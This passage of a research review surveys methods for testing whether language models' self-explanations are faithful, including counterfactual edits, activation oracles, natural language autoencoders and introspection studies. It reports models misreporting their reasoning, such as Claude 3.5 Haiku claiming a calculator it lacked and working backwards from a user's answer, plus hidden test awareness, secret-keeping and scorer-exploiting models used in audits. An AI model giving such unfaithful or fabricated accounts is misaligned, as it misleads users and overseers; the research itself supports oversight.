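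One example from GPT-5.2 looks more like bias. In a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have produced one such reversal. But the moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes.

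### Prediction without mechanism

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
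| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than explanations from other models in every family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, but that claim needs the more direct evidence from research on introspection. The other models' explanations still delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, which is at least as striking because those models had seen only the answer they were explaining.

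So most of these explanations' usefulness can't come from reporting the model's internal computation. An outsider can say that older patients have more heart disease, and the predictor will then expect the diagnosis to change with age. The remaining few points might come from the model reading its own activations, or from leanings that shape both its decisions and the arguments it tends to write.

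An explanation can also, in principle, predict behaviour perfectly but describe the wrong mechanism. Two different formulas predict every output of the earlier network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on. Both would get an NSG of 1, whichever one the network computes. But a correct list of the attention heads involved in a behaviour would probably score close to 0, because the predictor couldn't use it.

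Similarly, if the model's output includes the statement that it would have answered "Kampala" without the document, an observer can use this to predict its answer when the document is missing. Like the deletion test, the statement doesn't show whether the model used the document when it was there.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the reasoning process itself, while NSG covers only what that process implies for a few similar inputs. Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know how a model will treat the next patient has good reason to care about prediction.

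### Editing the question until the answer flips

A counterfactual makes a prediction about the model's own behaviour that anyone can check. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify texts and then change each text as little as possible so that their own classification would flip. The researchers gave the edited text back to the same model and counted the successes:

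flip rate = (edits that change the model's answer) / (all edits)

The texts were film reviews, which the models had to call positive or negative, and sentence pairs, where they had to judge how one sentence related to the other. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 1 billion and just over 70 billion weights. Size had a correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate, and each doubling added about 12 percentage points. The roughly six doublings from 1 to 70 billion add up to more than 70 points, so this trend can't continue for long in larger models. Mayne and colleagues saw NSG rise with size among Qwen 3 models but found no clear trend among the commercial ones.

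Part of the improvement may come from writing skill. Larger models are better at imitating negative reviews, which helps them turn a positive review into a negative one. Another model's edits might flip the first model's answer just as often. Comparing a model's own edits with an outsider's, as Mayne and colleagues did for explanations, would help separate self-knowledge from writing skill.

One prompt asked the model to name its reasons and then edit the words they referred to. The resulting edits were smaller and closer to the passages human annotators had marked as evidence, but they flipped the model's answer less often. A developer who relied on human approval would therefore have picked the wrong prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful.

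A model can fail this test and still be right about the general direction, since its edit may be slightly too small to change the answer. A counterfactual can also be true but uninformative. "I would have answered 'Nairobi' if you had asked about Kenya" will pass the test every time, but it doesn't help explain why the model answered "Kampala".

### Training for faithful explanations

Ordinary training rewards explanations that people like. Researchers have tried to reward faithful explanations instead, but they need examples of these or a way to score how faithful an explanation is.

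Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made examples using input attribution, hiding each word of a text in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer fell.

In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers then trained the model to name that word, black it out, or replace it with one that reverses the sentiment, such as "love". An explanation counted as faithful if removing or replacing the word changed the model's answer. The table gives the share of explanations that were faithful for two sizes of Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2, on short social media messages.

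| Form of explanation | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Black out the word | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on correct sentiment labels alone brought no such improvement. Results on two other tasks were more mixed, and a few scores fell. Learning one form of explanation also helped with the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format.

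The scores look low partly because removing a single word often doesn't change the answer. In a sample of the training examples, removing the most influential word changed it only 30% to 34% of the time, so the smaller model came close to its teacher's performance. Removal tests can also miss both "hate" and "awful" when either word alone is enough for a negative label, and the smaller model would have inherited this weakness.

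Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the model's own behaviour. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he did so to be helpful. Then the researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. If the model now says he wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

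r = 1 if (the word changed the answer) and (the explanation mentions it) are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise

This closes a loophole in the hint test. The researchers balanced the data so that the inserted words mattered in half of the cases, so a model that mentions every word, or none, earns only half of the possible reward. They evaluated the results by measuring the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether the model mentioned it. For instance, a model that mentions 75% of the words that mattered and 25% of those that didn't has a correlation of 0.5.

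The researchers had first trained the models to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models often wrote that the word had no effect. With reinforcement learning, the correlation between the explanations and the truth reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

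A second experiment used opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The paper reports the same two correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for the yes-or-no training and for reinforcement learning. An exact match between two different tasks may well be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

These models may have learned less about themselves than the scores suggest. A model can learn from many examples which kinds of words tend to change answers, and anyone with the same examples could learn that too. The researchers also labelled the words that mattered before training began and didn't update the labels as the model changed, so some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. Skills hardly carried over between the two kinds of hint. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation for opinions was 0.18, and Qwen showed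 no transfer.

The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged that a word hadn't mattered. Cheah and colleagues note that this avoids false mentions but can leave out context that a reader needs.

### Text is all it takes

Self-explanation requires less access than any other method, because a user only has to ask the model a question and doesn't need its weights, activations or training data. The tests in this section also need only text, as long as the tester can change the prompt and run it again. For example, after Llama answers "Kampala [1]", a user can ask what it would have said if Document 1 had named Nairobi, then edit the document and run the prompt again to compare the answers.

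Some companies hide their models' chains of thought. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days before the release. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, according to OpenAI, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

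## Training models to describe activations in words

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can write that it took "Kampala" from Document 1, but ordinary training never compares such a statement with what happened inside the model. Researchers with access to the activations can add that comparison to training. They give an activation to a language model, have it write an answer or a description, and adjust that language model until its text agrees with something they measured in the model under study.

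Training a model to describe activations in words falls between attribution and self-explanation. As in patching, the input is an activation, and the training target comes from the model's internals. But a language model writes the output as prose, so it can be fluent and wrong, just like a self-explanation.

### Learning from finished experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model (the explainer) to answer three kinds of question about another (the target).

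| Question | What the explainer receives | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | The feature's direction, as a vector | An existing label on Neuronpedia |
| How would this patch change the output? | A prompt and the activation to patch in | Running the patch |
| Would the answer change without this hint? | A multiple-choice question with a hint | Removing the hint and running the target again |

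In a typical patching question, the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the activation comes from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change from "France" and, if so, to what.

Li and colleagues inserted the activation into the explainer's prompt in place of one token's usual vector. If the explainer's vectors had a different number of dimensions, they first converted the activation with a matrix trained along with the explainer. They trained the explainer with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

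The researchers compared several explainers on features of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they had left out of training. Another language model rated how well each description matched the feature's existing label. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which have no labels. For these, the score is the correlation, times 100, between the real activation pattern and the pattern predicted from the description.

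| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix trained from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no explainer training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

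Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The 70-billion-weight Llama also improved a lot once its matrix had learned to align its activations with the target's. So having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model, and Li and colleagues also found that this similarity predicts performance.

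A model that explains itself also needs fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, and Qwen reached 35%.

An explainer that learns from an interpretability tool also learns the tool's errors. A program writes most feature labels from texts that activate the feature, and it can misinterpret those texts, as Ameisen and colleagues did with an addition feature. If the explainer repeats such a mistake, a judge who compares its answer with the label will mark the answer correct. On held-out features, the trained explainer's descriptions predicted the real activations slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against 43.3), which is some evidence that the labels are noisy. Training on many labels can average out random errors but not systematic ones.

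The answers to the other two kinds of question come from real runs of the target model, but they miss whatever those experiments miss. If either the document or the weights alone would be enough for the model to answer "Kampala", even a perfectly trained explainer would report that the document made no difference.

### Questions about an activation

Li and colleagues' questions all have a fixed form, whereas an activation oracle is a model that accepts any question about another model's activations, such as "Is the assistant relying on a document?" For *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. The examples included questions about instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation's position.

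Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in the text, so the oracle can't copy it from there. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

In the tests described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, about half of the free-text answers that released oracles gave on safety tasks were too generic to check. Barez and colleagues report that standard benchmarks for such methods can be solved without access to the target model's internals. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words.

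### Into English and back

An oracle's answer can also follow from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model read "Kampala" in the document, "yes" is a reasonable guess whatever the activation contains. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this by asking no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system of two models that works like this:

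1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers save one activation, h, from a middle or late layer.
2. The activation verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The activation reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the chosen layer, reads only the description and produces a vector, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

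The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors, and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.8, and reconstruction from the descriptions gives 0.24. The FVE is then 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄.

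The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients cannot pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h.

This loss does not require the text to be in English or to be true. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both copies learn from pairs of activations and summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the summaries by reading short texts and describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style.

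A readable description could still encode information in something other than its meaning, such as the order of its passages. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only a little, which is good evidence that the information is mostly in the meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it helped to find out why an early version sometimes switched languages. In a separate test, an AI agent investigated a model that the company had trained to exploit the known biases of a scoring program. With a verbaliser, the agent could identify this motive without seeing the training data. However, while a verbaliser for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring program, those for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

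Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When one of these oracles was asked about a question on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

### From rabbit to mouse

Opus 4.6 continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting vectors, Δ, to steer the model:

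h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the steering. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the words correspond to directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because Δ comes from the reconstructor. If the reconstructor can turn text about mice into a mouse-like vector, Δ might steer the model the same way even if the verbaliser had described a rabbit that the original activation did not represent.

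Another experiment addresses a simpler objection, that writing "mouse" in the description merely makes the model say "mouse". The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the steered model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector acts much like a new sentence in the prompt. The state affects the choice on both readings, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. The weaker reading seems safer, especially because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered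 how often the model gave even numbers.

### Good reconstruction, false sentences

The descriptions contain many false details. For example, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as naming a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

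The loss allows this because the reward favours any description that the reconstructor can use, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) makes explicit. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Nairobi" whenever the activation is about Kampala, and "Kampala" whenever it is about Nairobi. The reconstructor can learn the swap, and the FVE will be the same as with the correct names.

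Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, found evidence of this difference. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his system's descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers were better than the system at classifying the same activations.

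A partial check is to delete a claim from the description and reconstruct the activation again. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser with an independent one. If the verbaliser and its own reconstructor had learned to swap Kampala and Nairobi, an independent reconstructor wouldn't have learned the same swap. The two reconstructors could still share mistakes learned from the same kind of summaries.

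In summer 2026, researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only Claude's summaries. In one version, they told Claude to make every statement false. Another model then checked the claims in the finished descriptions against the original texts.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after training | Claims judged accurate |
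|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made accurate claims about ten times as often. Reinforcement learning lowered the normal version's accuracy below the 21% it had after the warm start, but it did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

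This is partly because Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A verbaliser trained only on the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of the description apparently adds little to the score, so training does little to make it true.

The model was small and the training data were a fifth of what Anthropic had used, so the 7.6% shouldn't be applied to larger models. Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 got 64% of themes, 28% of named entities and 24% of details right. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version, which makes FVE look even less suitable as a measure of truth.

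### Does a model know itself better?

Li and colleagues see their results as evidence of privileged access, which usually means that a model has information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of people knowing that they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour.

The scores for describing features are poor evidence of this, because every explainer received the same vector and the self-explainer may just be better at reading it. A copy of Llama has weights that already fit Llama's activations, while Qwen has to learn an unfamiliar format. This would explain why Llama-3-8B did so well and why the larger Llama needed a better matrix.

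The questions about hints are more informative, because the explainers received only text. After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the effect of removing a hint on its own answer in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's answer in 58.1%. Untrained Qwen was exactly right in 8.9% of cases and predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6%, although it mattered in about half. But Qwen can easily predict what it would answer without the hint by answering the question while ignoring the hint. This method uses Qwen's weights, which Llama lacks, but doesn't inspect any record of the original run.

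Other experiments on self-prediction leave the same explanation open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues asked models, without fine-tuning them, to predict, for example, a particular word of their next response or their own choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

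In another of their tasks, a model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word. The copy never had the activations that produced the clues, so success shows only that the two make the same associations. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour slightly better than an outsider's, and this could have a similar cause.

A model's report about itself is not always more accurate than another model's guess. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than the other models did, and seem to have relied on cues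 such as whether the prompt asked for something factual.

### Injected concepts

Researchers can change a model's activations without changing the prompt, so that the text gives no clue to the change. In concept injection, they add a vector that represents a concept while the model reads an unrelated prompt, then ask whether it notices anything. Claude models detected the injection more often than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the experiment and distinguishes this kind of introspection from self-prediction, which it attributes to a model's access to its own learned abstractions.

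In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but object that the trials were all either normal or injected, so a model that merely registered an unusual state would give the same answers as one that recognised an intervention. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish them from real ones. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, so their result doesn't settle what those models detected.

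Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that bears directly on "Kampala [1]". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured, from models' activations, how strongly a remembered fact competed with a contradictory one in the prompt. They sorted the results into three categories and asked the models to predict the category from examples. In one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the starting vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. The predictions are therefore no evidence that the models can tell whether memory or the prompt has the stronger influence.

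### Correct reports with the wrong cause

A model's report about its own state can be accurate almost every time and still not depend on that state. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on the names of capital cities. A model trained to report the neuron's activation could learn to give a high number whenever it reads a capital's name. Its reports would be correct for ordinary text, but the model would still give a high number if a researcher switched the neuron off.

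Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned small models to report the activation of a neuron, the attention between two tokens or the presence of a learned feature. They tested each model once with the natural values and once with the value overwritten during the run, to see whether the report changed to match.

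| | Report follows overwritten values | Report ignores overwritten values |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for natural values | The model reads the state | Causal bypass |
| Inaccurate for natural values | The model detects only disturbances | The model doesn't report the state |

Ordinary fine-tuning often led to causal bypass. For signals in late layers, at tokens well before the question, the reports matched the natural values but correlated with the overwritten ones only at chance level. The reports were more accurate for signals in early layers at tokens close to the question, where the correlation reached 0.86 for neurons in layer two.

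Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training:

loss = w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on overwritten values) + β · (change in the model's ordinary behaviour)

This removed most of the bypass, with the largest gains in the middle layers. For neurons, w = 0.01 worked best, which put nearly all of the weight on the overwritten values. The reports also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But a model trained to report some neurons or layers could not report others, and each addition required more data. Even 100 neurons is a lot for this method, and nobody knows in advance which 100 will matter for "Kampala".

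Reports about broader matters are harder to test by overwriting activations. For example, Cheah and colleagues trained models to report whether an inserted word had changed their answer, but nobody knows which activation, if any, a researcher should overwrite to test this. Explainers that receive only a feature's vector are less likely to rely on guessing, since they have no accompanying text to guess from.

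### Weights, chips and patience

All of these methods need access to the target model's activations, and the strongest versions start from a copy of its weights. Users of a commercial model therefore depend on its developer for these explanations. For open models, Karvonen and colleagues have released trained oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalisers, which people can try on Neuronpedia.

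| What the researchers trained | Target model | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 hours (H100) |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 hours (H200) |
| Autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | About 576 hours (H100) |
| A reporter for one neuron | Llama-3.2-1B | 1–4 hours (A40 or L40S) |

Even the autoencoder takes little compute to train compared with a cross-layer transcoder on a 9-billion-weight model, which would take an estimated 3,844 hours. Using the autoencoder is the more demanding part, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer, so they apply the method to selected passages.

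### Encoded, but was it used?

Suppose a verbaliser reads Llama's activation just before "Kampala" and writes that a document names Kampala as the capital of Uganda. This may be true of the activation, but Llama has just read the document, so its activations would probably encode that statement even if the answer came from what it learned in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* states this limit in its definition of faithfulness, which covers whether each claim is true of the activation but not what the model later does with that activation.

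The same gap affects one of the most important uses of autoencoders, detecting when a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, descriptions from Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 test sets. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned evaluation in its own text. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards awareness of a test raised it. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would respond the same way. And even if the model represented the situation as a test, it might have behaved the same way without that representation.

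In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the "mouse" description. Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although the original description at that point mentioned a rabbit. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The plan may have been readable in Opus at a layer where changing it no longer affected the rhyme, or the reconstruction may have been too rough.

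For the answer "Kampala [1]", a researcher could edit the description so that the document names Nairobi, convert the edit into a vector and add it to Llama's activation. If the answer changed to "Nairobi", the model would at least be able to use a statement encoded in that activation. If the answer stayed the same, the document's statement could still have influenced it through another layer or token.

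## Checking one kind of explanation against another

Neither a description of Llama's activations nor Llama's own account can establish by itself that "Kampala" came from the document. A researcher can learn more from either one by comparing it with a different kind of explanation of the same output. Arithmetic is a good place to try this, because there are several ways to add two numbers, each with different intermediate steps.

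### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The attribution graph for "95" instead shows two parallel paths, with no step that carries a 1. On one path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. The paths combine at the output to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

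The researchers drew the graph for the bare sum and again for the conversation, and found the same features both times, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two different prompts. An intervention also supports the path for the last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in some academic references, for example to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 + 36 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

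Haiku's explanation is partly right. It matches the graph on the last digit, which comes from combining 6 and 9, but differs on the tens. The graph is incomplete, so Haiku might also carry a 1 in some way that the transcoder didn't capture, but the explanation would still omit the estimate.

One could reply that Haiku was describing how people add, not how it had added. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants a method that somebody else could follow. Haiku gave such a method, and it correctly justifies the answer 95. The reply also fits the explanation from Lindsey and colleagues that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding developed through a separate process, so the two need not match.

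Haiku's answer, though, is literally a report of what it did, and it would have misled a user who wanted to know how Haiku adds. The reply matters more for how far the case generalises, because the case shows what Haiku writes in response to an ordinary question, which may be less than it could report. A more direct test would be to ask Haiku whether it carried or estimated, both for sums it answers in one word and for sums where it writes out the carrying first. Claiming to have carried every time would show that its reports don't depend on the method it used. Correct choices would be harder to interpret, since Haiku might just be checking whether the conversation contains written steps.

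### A square root and two cosines

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also compared graphs with three chains of thought, in which the written steps come before the answer and could affect it.

| Problem | What Haiku writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | It takes the square root | A computation of the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
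| Cosine of 23,423, to be multiplied by 5, where the user got 4 by hand | The cosine is 0.8, which leads to 4 | A division of 4 by 5, which gives 0.8 |

The chain for the square root is faithful, at least for the step Lindsey and colleagues examined. The claim about the calculator is false whatever the graph shows, because Haiku had no calculator. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that the graph missed a computation. For instance, Haiku might favour certain digits because the cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

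With the user's answer in the prompt, Haiku worked backwards. It needed a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, so it presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which gives about 3.8 when multiplied by 5. A reader who checked only the written steps would find a small rounding error and might not suspect that Haiku had started from the answer.

Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which is good evidence that the backward route contributed. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. For the cosine, Haiku's chain consistently ended at the new suggestion. For the square root, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8, though with some second-guessing.

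A user without access to the weights could also have told these two chains apart by changing the suggestion in the prompt. The graph adds the intermediate step, the division by 5. It doesn't show why Haiku relied on the user's answer, because the method takes attention as given. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for in these prompts, which made the comparison easier than it would be in an audit of an unfamiliar behaviour.

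### The texts behind an attention head

An attribution graph treats the feature for 6 and 9 as given, but training must have produced it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which training texts produced a particular unit. They use the influence function with two changes:

influence of text z on unit u = −∇ᵤfᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z)

Here f measures how well the unit does its job, rather than how probable an output is. The subscript u means the gradients and the Hessian cover only the unit's own weights. EK-FAC approximates the inverse of this Hessian.

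Most of the experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Kampala Road" and later "Kampala" again, an induction head raises the score of "Road" as the next word. For an induction head, f is the head's direct contribution to the logits of the correct continuations in repeated random sequences.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They found the stretch of training in which the heads form, scored all the texts from that stretch, and repeated that part of the training. In some runs, they duplicated the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total. In others, they left those texts in place but ignored their gradients, so the model didn't learn from them. They kept the original data order and random seeds.

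Ignoring the influential texts delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random texts had hardly any effect. The researchers judged the heads by where they attended, whereas f measures what the heads add to the output, so the test didn't just repeat the calculation behind the scores. The results are clearer than those of Luo and colleagues, who found that deleting influential examples had weak effects on what a model refuses. We can't tell why, because the two studies differ in many ways, including the stage of training and the share of the data they changed.

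The influential texts were highly repetitive. Many contained XML, LaTeX or code, and some were strings of meaningless characters. Texts that scored highly for one induction head also influenced the other heads.

The experiments don't show that the heads depended on these particular texts. The heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without the changes. They also still grew stronger when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts in the window. The influential texts seem necessary only for the timing of the circuit's development, though Chen and colleagues call them necessary for the development itself. Almost any large sample of text contains repetition, just as thousands of pages may name Uganda's capital.

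They also used the scores to design new data. A language model extracted patterns from the 2,000 most influential texts for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate similar ones. Adding the generated texts strengthened the induction heads in all four models.

| Model | Head score without the new texts | With the new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
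| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

When the patterns came from Pythia-160M itself, its score rose only to 0.521. This suggests the useful patterns aren't specific to one model, although this is a single comparison.

The models' ability to use earlier text when predicting later text rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability, but concede that something else could affect both. For example, repetitive training texts might also improve other units that use the context.

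The method counts only a text's effect through the unit's own weights. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that keep track of the previous token, so if a text helps an induction head by improving one of those earlier heads, the method doesn't count that effect. The researchers also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but they only inspected the highest-ranked texts and didn't retrain the models.

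For a head that copies "Kampala" from Document 1 into the answer, the method would probably find texts from which the model learned to copy, whether or not they mention Uganda. These texts would help explain how the model can use a document. An ordinary influence function for the answer "Kampala" would instead be used to find texts that made that word more likely.

### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

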